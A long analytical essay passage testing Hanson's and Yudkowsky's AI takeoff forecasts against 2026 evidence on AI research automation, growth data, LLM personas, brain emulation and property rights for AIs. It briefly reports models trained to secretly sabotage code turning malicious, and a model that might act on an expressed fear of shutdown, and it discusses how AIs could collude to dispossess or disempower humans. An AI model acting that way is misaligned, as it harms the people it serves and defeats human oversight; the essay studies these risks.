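| r = 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 14.6 months |
| r = 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| r = 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

In the last row, all the doublings together would take about twenty months, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to slow or stop the growth.

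Computing power for experiments is the most likely limit. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's estimate, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same computers multiplies research output by only 1.4. Every doubling in the row for r = 2 then takes six months, and an explosion would need r above 2. The limit is tighter still if ideas are worthless until they are tested in large training runs. But better software can reduce the computing power that small experiments need, and AI researchers may choose their experiments more carefully.

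Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) used the assessment to examine the loop in three stages. Better models had added much more research labour than Davidson expected. That labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck objection. A shortage could still begin to slow progress later, which is the version of the objection Davidson had always found most plausible. Progress also seemed to have become somewhat easier for a given amount of research. Davidson came to think it much more likely that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow.

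Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no clear bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Lifland and colleagues all now forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one METR's figures imply. That surprise is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously but also not to rely heavily on the revised forecast.

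The bottleneck on AI research affects whether one developer pulls away, as well as how fast progress goes. If computing power limits research, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most chips, and several American companies own a great many. A firm with slightly better software couldn't quickly turn that lead into a much larger share of the world's chips. If software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress, a small head start is worth much more.

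### A lead of four months

A four-month lead is now valuable but ordinary. According to The Next Web, the length of task that AI can reliably complete has recently doubled about every four months, so the leader's model can handle tasks about twice as long as the follower's can. Epoch AI compares the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That difference was enough to win customers but nowhere near enough to overpower a rival.

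By the earlier calculation, the same four-month lag would give the leader a sixteenfold advantage if abilities doubled every month, and more than 250-fold if they doubled every two weeks. These figures assume that copying wouldn't also speed up, but Hanson thought it might.

So far the lag has not shrunk. Epoch's average rose from three months to four while Anthropic's own progress roughly doubled. This is only weak evidence against Hanson's view, because the difference is small and concerns open-weight models, whose developers also faced restrictions on chips and distillation. Fast AI researchers could help a rival reproduce a method within days once they knew roughly what it was, but they couldn't build a data centre that quickly, obtain an export licence, or distil a model that its owner had decided not to release.

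The most important gap is between the unreleased models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no one has publicly measured it. If it is a few months, as it seems to be from their released models, none of them could pull away at today's pace. At the faster pace Hanson forecast for the next era, one of them could, unless the gap had shrunk to a few weeks by then.

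## Whether the economy has begun to speed up

If AI is starting a new growth era of the kind Hanson forecast, output should eventually grow faster across many industries. Outsiders can check for this in public national accounts, though they can't measure the gap between unreleased models. Hanson looked for early signs of such a change before language models had much commercial use.

### Hanson's search for an automation revolution

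In the 2010s many commentators predicted that AI would soon take over a large share of jobs. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) checked this prediction against 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They reasoned that a new kind of automation should raise the overall level of automation or change which jobs machines take over.

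They found no sign of either. Twenty-five job features predicted more than half of the variation in automation, and the best predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, which fits assembly lines better than neural networks. The same features mattered throughout the twenty years, and jobs that became more automated didn't, on average, change in pay or employment. An article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics also found little support for a general acceleration of job losses in the occupations that commentators usually cite.

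In his blog post *Automation*, Hanson admitted that the experts' standards might have drifted. If people call a job "highly automated" only by comparison with other jobs of the day, the ratings could stay flat while machines take over more work. This weakens the finding about the level of automation more than the finding about which jobs machines take over. In May 2025 he added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data changed little. Those years include only the beginning of commercial language models.

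After ChatGPT appeared, Hanson argued in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* that AI is a general purpose technology, like steam, electricity and personal computers. Each took decades to have a large effect because firms had to reorganise their work around it. One reader objected that AI seemed to be improving at least five times faster than internet technology had in the 1990s. The reply under the post was that personal experience is the wrong measure, and that using AI to change big parts of the economy would be more relevant. Another reader proposed a bet on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, and Hanson said he would bet that they "won't go far out of the usual ranges".

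He also told the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that benchmarks poorly predict how AI performs in the economy, and that automation grows steadily even though computing power grows exponentially. If he is right, what customers pay for AI and how much work they give it are better signs of its economic effect than test scores.

### Revenue, investment and productivity

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. That is equivalent to about 0.3% of US output, too little to change the growth rate much.

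Twelvefold annual growth can't continue for long without showing up in economic output, though. Two more years of it would take Anthropic's annual revenue from $68 billion to roughly $10 trillion, or about 30% of current US output. Growth has already slowed to about 47% in the latest quarter, which compounds to less than fivefold in a year. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of economic growth, since some customers pay for AI by spending less on other things, and others get far more value from it than they pay for.

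Investment has had a larger effect so far. The United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of its output, on data centres and the equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Furman, a Harvard economist, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Spending above the earlier trend reached 1.3% of output, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. This extra investment alone had therefore raised output by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend, bring the total to about 0.6%.

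The 0.3% is the total rise in output over a little more than two years, so it added only about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. If data-centre spending stays at the rate expected for the end of 2026, the gain will level off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028. Furman's estimate covers only the United States, while Hanson's forecast was about the world economy, which also includes the output of the foreign factories that make the imported equipment.

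A year earlier, Furman had published a figure that seemed to imply a much bigger effect. He calculated that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without data centres and information technology (reported in Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). But that calculation only subtracts one category of spending from the total. The later simulation also accounts for imports and for the higher interest rates that the boom causes, which discourage other investment.

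None of these estimates includes gains from people using AI to produce more. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Output per hour rose by about 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

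Total output has grown faster than that. The first official estimate of third-quarter growth was an annual rate of 3.4%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). On 25 November 2026 the government raised its third-quarter estimate to 4.3% (Axios 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). One quarter of fast growth is weak evidence of a new trend, especially when business investment was growing at 12.7% a year and output per hour at an ordinary pace.

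Some economists are more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, described the theory of a productivity J-curve, in which firms spend years learning to use a new technology before they see the benefit. On that theory, the benefit is now arriving. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

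### How unautomated tasks hold back growth

Even if every firm used AI heavily, growth might rise slowly. Charles Jones explains why in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, summer 2026), using a model of "weak links" in which making anything takes several tasks, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The best desktop computers now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the economists who use them aren't 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

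Suppose production takes two equally important tasks, one easy to automate and one hard. Let E and H be the amounts of each, both starting at 1. In the simplest version of the model, total output is

Y = 1 / (½ × 1/E + ½ × 1/H)

If AI doubles how much of the easy task gets done and people do the hard one as before, output rises to 1 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 1.33. Ten times as much of the easy task raises output to 1.82, and an unlimited amount raises it to 2.

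The limit depends on how well the tasks can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The equation above assumes an elasticity of 0.5. The last column of the table uses 0.2, as does one of Jones's illustrations.

| Amount of the easy task | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.19 |
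| Unlimited | 2 | 1.19 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by only 19%.

The same model allows for enormous growth later. If machines can do an unlimited amount of the tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and the elasticity is one half, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For software, about 2% of the US economy, the gain is 2%. Output rises tenfold if s is 90% and a hundredfold if s is 99%, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

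Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a full growth model on this idea in *Past Automation and Future AI*. In their model, automation also helps people find new ideas. They estimate that automation accounts for around half of past growth. In an early 2026 version of the paper, they found that if AI continues the historical pattern, output will be only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060. In a much faster scenario, where machines get better at every automated task as quickly as computer chips have improved, growth reaches up to 13% a year, enough to double the economy in under six years.

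These results depend heavily on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones assumes too slow a pace of automation, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The elasticity is uncertain too. Firms can sometimes redesign their work to need less of whatever is scarce, as shops did when they let customers serve themselves.

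The model also implies that cheap AI should raise labour's share of income as long as AI is confined to the same tasks, and lower it only as AI spreads to new ones. In the two-task example, the easy task starts with half of all income. When it becomes ten times as plentiful, its share falls to about 9%, and the people who do the hard task get the rest.

Labour's share of US income is falling. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of income in the third quarter. If this continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half. The fall fits Hanson's account of machines that replace workers, but it is doubtful that AI is the main cause, because Carollo and colleagues found that AI has had only small effects on the labour market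 so far.

### Korinek's three-year explosion

The economist Anton Korinek thinks growth could rise much sooner. He told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that full automation of AI research could bring "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years". Like Jones, he now works at Anthropic, where he leads research on the economics of very powerful AI. He agrees that AI's effect isn't yet visible in the figures for growth, productivity or unemployment.

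Korinek's three years start when AI research is fully automated, which hasn't happened yet. If it happens in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, the explosion could come around 2030. The weak-link model doesn't rule this out, since 1/(1 − s) has no upper limit as s approaches 100%. But AI research is only one part of the economy, and for the rest to explode too, the improved AI would have to take over other jobs within those three years, including physical ones, or design robots that could.

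Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, doubt that this can happen so fast. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. Anthropic's scenarios have growth rates of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, with 12% unemployment in the fastest, according to *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), a blog post from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy.

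*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Better benchmark results are therefore unlikely to settle their disagreement.

### Broad growth or one company's growth

For the next few years, Jones and Tonetti's main simulation implies growth close to its usual rate, and Hanson's bet implies much the same. Moll and Imas's baseline would mean the fastest sustained US growth in decades. Korinek's argument implies little about growth until AI research is fully automated, when it implies a very sharp rise. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with any of these, because a company whose AI is improving itself doesn't have to sell anything first.

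Total growth doesn't show whether a takeoff is distributed or local. If one company produces 1% of world output and grows tenfold in a year while everything else grows by 2%, world output rises by about 11%, the same as if every industry had grown by 11%.

In a distributed takeoff, output per hour should rise in many industries and countries, and most of the gains should go to firms that use AI rather than to its developers. In a local takeoff, one developer's share of the world's profits or computing power should climb steeply. An even clearer warning of a local takeoff would be a leading developer diverting its chips from paying customers to its own research, so that its revenue stalled just as its abilities were improving fastest.

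The present figures don't fit either pattern well. Furman found that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. The gains are remarkably concentrated, but a rise shared by seven firms is not a local takeoff. Meanwhile, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of US output to 16.1%. If the whole economy were speeding up, firms should be investing more in ordinary factories and offices too.

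Slow growth so far refutes neither Hanson's forecast nor Yudkowsky's. In Hanson's growth model, a new era starts as a small, fast sector that hardly affects the total, and Yudkowsky expected the decisive improvement to happen inside one project. But neither man can count ordinary growth as support, since many people who expect no takeoff predicted it too. Continued slow growth would be harder for Hanson to explain if AI could do nearly every job, including physical ones, for less than a human wage, because in the model he used for ems, growth then jumps from about 4% a year to 45%.

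## Whether large language models are the human-like minds Hanson expected

Hanson's em economy runs on copies of particular people, which nobody has yet made. But language models are trained mostly on human writing, and companies can copy them as easily as any other file. Some people therefore see them as a cheap, rough form of emulation that has arrived early. *Welcome to the decade of Em* (Ozyrus, 2023) used the word "ems" for AutoGPT agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps. In its example, a company could use many of these agents to do its marketing and keep one human expert to check the results. Once the expert was approving everything unchanged, another agent could take over the checking.

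Much of Hanson's economic analysis requires only workers that are competent and cheap to copy, and language models now meet that description for a growing number of tasks. His predictions about what ems would want and how they would treat one another depend on human-like minds, and it is much less certain that language models have them.

### Characters learned from human writing

The most developed case for a resemblance is *The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). It starts from the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Suppose the network has to continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To do this well, it must keep track of what each of them wants and knows. After training on enough such texts, the resulting base model can play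 many characters. In the next stage, post-training, developers reward helpful and accurate answers. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines one character, the Assistant, and users are mostly talking to that character.

The theory explains some otherwise odd results. When researchers trained models to secretly insert security flaws into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. These behaviours have little in common, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. When the user's prompts in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, writing it was not a sign of bad character, and the wider malice didn't appear.

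Models also pick up human details that developers had no reason to teach. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie and would deliver products in person. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

Other studies suggest that these characters form early and from ordinary text. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on the characters' traits, although the stories gave no direct evidence of what the Assistant was like. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. The patterns were already present in one model, OLMo-3, after 0.22% of the first stage of training, and researchers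 could still use most of them to steer the finished assistant. That study covered only four traits.

None of this establishes that the system is only the character. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures of the network. In one, it is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. The difference matters because the human-like part of the system would be a performance in the first picture. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is.

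### Predicting people without resembling them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argued in April 2023 that a system trained to predict people need not be like them. A writer can put down whatever comes to mind, but a predictor has to work out what that will be. Some web pages list a hash, a scrambled code calculated from a piece of text, followed by the text itself. The writer of such a page picks the text and then calculates the code, but a system predicting the text from the code would have to break it. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper may require knowing how the experiment would come out.

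Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to human mistakes. An actress can know you well enough to predict your errors and play you convincingly without being as error-prone as you are. He concluded that predicting all human text is a different and harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if the systems that learn to do it thought as humans do.

The argument works well against the belief that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky said that this belief was his target in the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The argument is weaker as an account of how the systems think. One critic there replied that humans and language models differ in the data they predict, in their design and in their limits, not in some mathematical fact about the task. No real network predicts perfectly, and we can infer little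 about how a limited network works from what perfect prediction would require. The most efficient way for a network to predict a person's habitual errors may be to reproduce the thinking that leads to them.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that human brains also constantly predict what they will sense next, yet nobody infers that people think only about their next sensation. Researchers therefore can't tell how human-like a model is from its training task alone and have to measure it.

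A different objection is that language models should not be compared with minds at all. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* restates an argument by Alison Gopnik and three colleagues that these models are cultural and social technologies and not "intelligent, autonomous agents". The claim that they are not such agents has held up poorly, because models now work as agents for hours at a time. But their human qualities could still come from culture and society.

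### Models in place of experimental subjects

Psychologists have tested the resemblance by measuring how well language models predict what people do. The best-known attempt is Centaur, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objected that this was a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, since good predictions don't explain how people reach their choices.

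Some critics also suspected Centaur of taking shortcuts, such as detecting that a participant keeps pressing the same key. Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* by training fourteen smaller models on the same data and then hiding parts of each experiment. When they hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but left their choices visible, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so the models do use the content of the experiments.

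Their knowledge transfers poorly to unfamiliar experiments, however. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. In that setting, all fourteen specially trained models beat the best model without the training, but only three did so on eighteen unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet concluded that such models are "not theories of cognition", though they are useful for estimating how predictable people are.

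Centaur's makers had trained it to behave like people, whereas most companies want an assistant that gives correct answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of turning models into assistants, using a larger collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Base models from three families predicted people's responses better than the finished assistants in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the base models became better at predicting people.

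The biases that models share with people show the same trend. Early language models made many of the errors of judgement that psychologists find in people, but these tend to disappear in newer models with more post-training. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human habits that base models pick up from text. This isn't inevitable, since Centaur's extra training made it better at predicting people's behaviour, even on new tasks. Developers could make more human-like assistants, but so far customers seem to pay for correct answers.

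By definition, an em behaves as one particular person would, not just like people in general. The closest test so far of whether language models can do this used "digital twins", which are models given detailed information about one individual. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins captured the differences between people perfectly.

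| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model given no information about the individual was almost as accurate as a full twin, which had hundreds of that person's answers. The full twins had a higher correlation, but at 0.197 it accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. They also varied less than the people did, relied on stereotypes and were too rational.

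Earlier results had looked much better. In one study of over 1,000 people, twins based on two-hour interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues note that the data aren't public, and that the interviews may have overlapped with the survey questions. The study also calculated correlations across all the questions one person answered, which raises a model's score for predicting answers that are popular with everyone.

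Larger surveys support the less favorable result. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared models with 67,201 people in 74 countries and found a systematic but modest match for individuals. The models reproduced most differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural differences. Binz and colleagues found that telling models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely improved their predictions of individuals. Present twins are closer to an average of many people than to a rough copy of one, though richer data or training on one person's records may improve them.

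### Watching the old program or running it

Hanson's account of emulation explains why this happens. He told Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* that a programmer can get an old program onto a new computer in two ways. One is to watch what the old program does, guess how it works and write something similar. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program without understanding it. An em comes from the second method, while a language model comes from something much closer to the first, with a training process in place of the programmer's guesswork.

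Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, similarly distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of them. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would most likely invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

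Hanson compared ems with language models on The Cognitive Revolution in February 2024. He and the host also compared human brains with legacy software, old programs that organisations keep using because they are too hard to replace, and discussed full human-level AI arriving in the next 60 to 90 years. In 2026 Hanson was still giving a talk on ems under the title of his book, which suggests he doesn't think language models have made the scenario obsolete.

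### Which em predictions carry over

Caplan predicted in 2016 on Econlib that ems would differ only modestly in practice from other general AIs, because firms would choose to copy robot-like people. Developers instead started with a system that can imitate almost anyone and trained it to be a diligent assistant. Several of Hanson's predictions hold for these assistants.

| Prediction for ems | Present-day example | Main difference |
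|---|---|---|
| Copies cost almost nothing to make | Anyone can download an open-weight model and run many copies of it | The number running at once still depends on hardware |
| Pay falls close to running cost | Rival hosting companies sell access to the same open-weight model, which pushes its price towards the cost of hardware and power | The money goes to the host, not the worker |
| Short-lived copies do single tasks | Anthropic had a separate copy of Claude rate how automated its research tasks were | The copy has no longer life to return to |
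| A few lineages supply most workers | The fourteen models in Oh and Gobet's study came from four families | One network can play many characters |

The prediction about pay applies best to open-weight models. The owner of a leading closed model can charge well above its running cost until a rival catches up, as the first firm with a cheap em could have done.

Short-lived copies suit language models even better than they suit ems, because ending one loses less learning. Most language models don't change their parameters during a job, so ending a copy loses only its working notes, which can be saved to a file first. But these models also don't build up the decades of experience that Hanson expected the most productive ems to have.

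The comparison between model families and em clans is looser, because the members of a clan all share one person's character and past. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers whether the individual in a language model might be a persona, or stable set of dispositions, rather than the network that produces it. If so, one network could contain several individuals. Personas can also change during a conversation. In a test described in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its Assistant character while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress. Copies of the same model might therefore behave less alike than copies of one person, depending on the conversations they have had.

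Hanson's account of loyalty doesn't carry over to language models, because it relies on ordinary human attachments and on trust between copies who remember the same life. His account of leisure doesn't carry over either, because a language model doesn't get tired. Hanson also predicted that ems would return to the religious attitudes of farming societies. That prediction depends on how people respond to hard lives, and there is no reason to expect the same response from a system that a company can retrain.

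Ems would inherit a fear of death from the brains that firms scanned, though Hanson expected them to learn not to mind the end of a short-lived copy. A language model may write as if it feared being shut down because people and fictional robots express similar fears in its training text. Whether or not it feels anything, it might act on the fear it expresses, just as Gemini's apparent panic seemed to affect its play. But developers can try to train such behaviour away. Hanson assumed that ems would be hard to redesign, and most of his predictions about their inner lives depend on that assumption.

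### How far brain emulation has come

Ems still need cheap computers, detailed brain scans and models of brain cells. Hanson told Scientific American that the scans must capture chemistry as well as structure, and that all three technologies would probably be good enough within roughly a century. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was still largely theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues used that roadmap as their starting point in 2025 and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation.

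Of the technologies that brain emulation requires, computers are the closest to ready. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified simulation of a mouse brain needs one or two terabytes of memory, and one of the best AI chips has 0.288 terabytes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the same memory per neuron, simulating it would take the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, far fewer than AI companies already use. A faithful emulation might need much more, because nobody knows which biological details it can leave out.

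Scanning is much further behind. To map the connections in a brain, researchers preserve it, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them under an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The largest human sample mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Electron microscopes also reveal little of the brain's chemistry, which Hanson had included in his requirements.

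The largest complete brain map so far is of a fruit fly. Researchers at Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus published the map, which covers the brain and nerve cord of an adult male, on 3 September 2026, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The map includes over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about half a million times as many.

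Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The wiring map records how many connections join each pair of neurons, but not the connections' exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. In most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, the simulated brain didn't handle the whole process from sensing to moving. Researchers have had more success with simple circuits. In a 2024 study, a model that gave every neuron the same electrical properties still reproduced some basic behaviour.

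The company Eon Systems went further in March 2026 by connecting a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons to a virtual body that walks and grooms itself. But the simulated fly can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), and an em with the same limitation couldn't learn a job.

At a neuroscience conference in November, another team presented a model that connects the fly's wiring to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许 2026) reported that when the virtual fly turned, some of its neurons showed activity like that of living flies making similar movements. This is better evidence than lifelike walking alone. In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill 2026), researchers made a virtual fly walk very realistically by connecting its body to the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, and training an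 artificial network to translate between the two.

Models of brain cells are therefore the least ready of the three technologies. To build and check them, researchers need recordings of living brains as well as maps of dead ones. Nobody has yet recorded every signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In mice, the limit is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

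AI could shorten the wait for ems, and better AI for tracing neurons is already one reason brain mapping has become so much cheaper. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* proposes skipping the full scan and training a network structured roughly like a brain on recordings from volunteers' brain implants, in the hope that it would learn to think as they do. The recordings would give the network far more information about a person than a diary or a questionnaire, but the proposal is speculative, and researchers would still have to show that the result was faithful to the person.

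Hanson's scenario left out competition between ems and AI. If ems do arrive, they would have to cost less than an AI that can do the same job to attract the investors he counted on, and the price of such AI is still falling.

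## Whether people would be safe among many competing AIs

AIs that do human jobs more cheaply than people could be dangerous even if no single AI pulls ahead of the rest. If they together come to own most of the world's wealth, people will depend on their restraint. Hanson thinks people could still live well in such a world, because law would protect their property and competition would limit how much the AIs working for them could take.

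### Law in place of shared values

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want. Most wanted weak, short-lived ones with no values of their own. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly agreed that it was very important for future robots to have the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that both groups had missed the main point.

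Hanson asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would want a place where others valued their skills, goods were cheap, and the law kept theft and violence in check. Few would choose a country because its people were weak or gave the right answers in a survey of values. He thought people should judge robots in the same way. While robots are roughly as capable as people, the best ones are productive and law-abiding, and what they want matters little if they get it mainly by trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be more like someone choosing a country to retire to. They will have little to sell, so they will mostly need neighbours who respect their savings.

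Hanson added the condition that robots should use the same law among themselves as they use with people, so that they couldn't abolish it without losing its protection themselves.

The researcher Katja Grace objected in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* that an AI that wanted you to be happy would be far better than one that only traded with you. She contrasted trading with the world economy with having the world economy want above all to please you. She is right about which outcome would be best, but Hanson was describing one that would be good enough.

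### Why strong AIs might leave weak people alone

Grace had doubted that law could restrain AIs much more powerful than people, but she partly changed her mind in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She described law as a very large group's commitment to side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. Such a commitment could deter AIs from robbing humans without relying on kindness. The AIs would have to recruit a majority of the world's power without anyone reporting them, and each recruit would have to worry that another majority might form against it after the robbery succeeded.

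Suppose humans own 1% of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs took the humans' share and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each would become about 1% richer. An AI would lose on average if the theft raised its chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point. If humans owned half, the AIs would double their wealth, and the risk would have to be above 50% to deter them.

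In "Two Visions of Heritage", an essay that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson wrote that he didn't expect future societies to enforce a system that gave most income to a few survivors from the past. But he thought they would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves, and that even a tiny fraction of their vast wealth would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky asked by what process the AIs would throw out a system that gave survivors most of the income, and Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it.

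The deterrent fails if AIs can rob humans without making themselves less safe. Grace saw that if a clear line separates humans from AIs, the AIs can treat humans as a special case and rob only them. She therefore preferred a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, all living under one law. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses a precedent in Tasmania, where British settlers dispossessed the Aboriginal people but went on respecting one another's property.

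AIs also need something to lose, and at present they can't own anything. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, proposes letting them own property to give them a stake in the legal system. Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar conclusion using game theory. They argue that under today's law, humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best by disempowering or destroying it, although conflict harms both. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. Hanson's argument therefore seems to need a legal order that doesn't yet exist. The same rights would help AIs accumulate wealth, and Hanson acknowledged in 2019 that AIs who could save might eventually control most capital.

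### When human labour is worth less than its upkeep

Shulman made the most direct objection in 2008, in the comments on "Emulations Go Foom". Hanson had written that self-interest would restrain the winners of the race to build brain emulations. Shulman replied that selfish rulers usually spare the people they dominate because they can trade with or tax them. Rulers lose that reason once people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive and the rulers have better uses for the resources those people consume.

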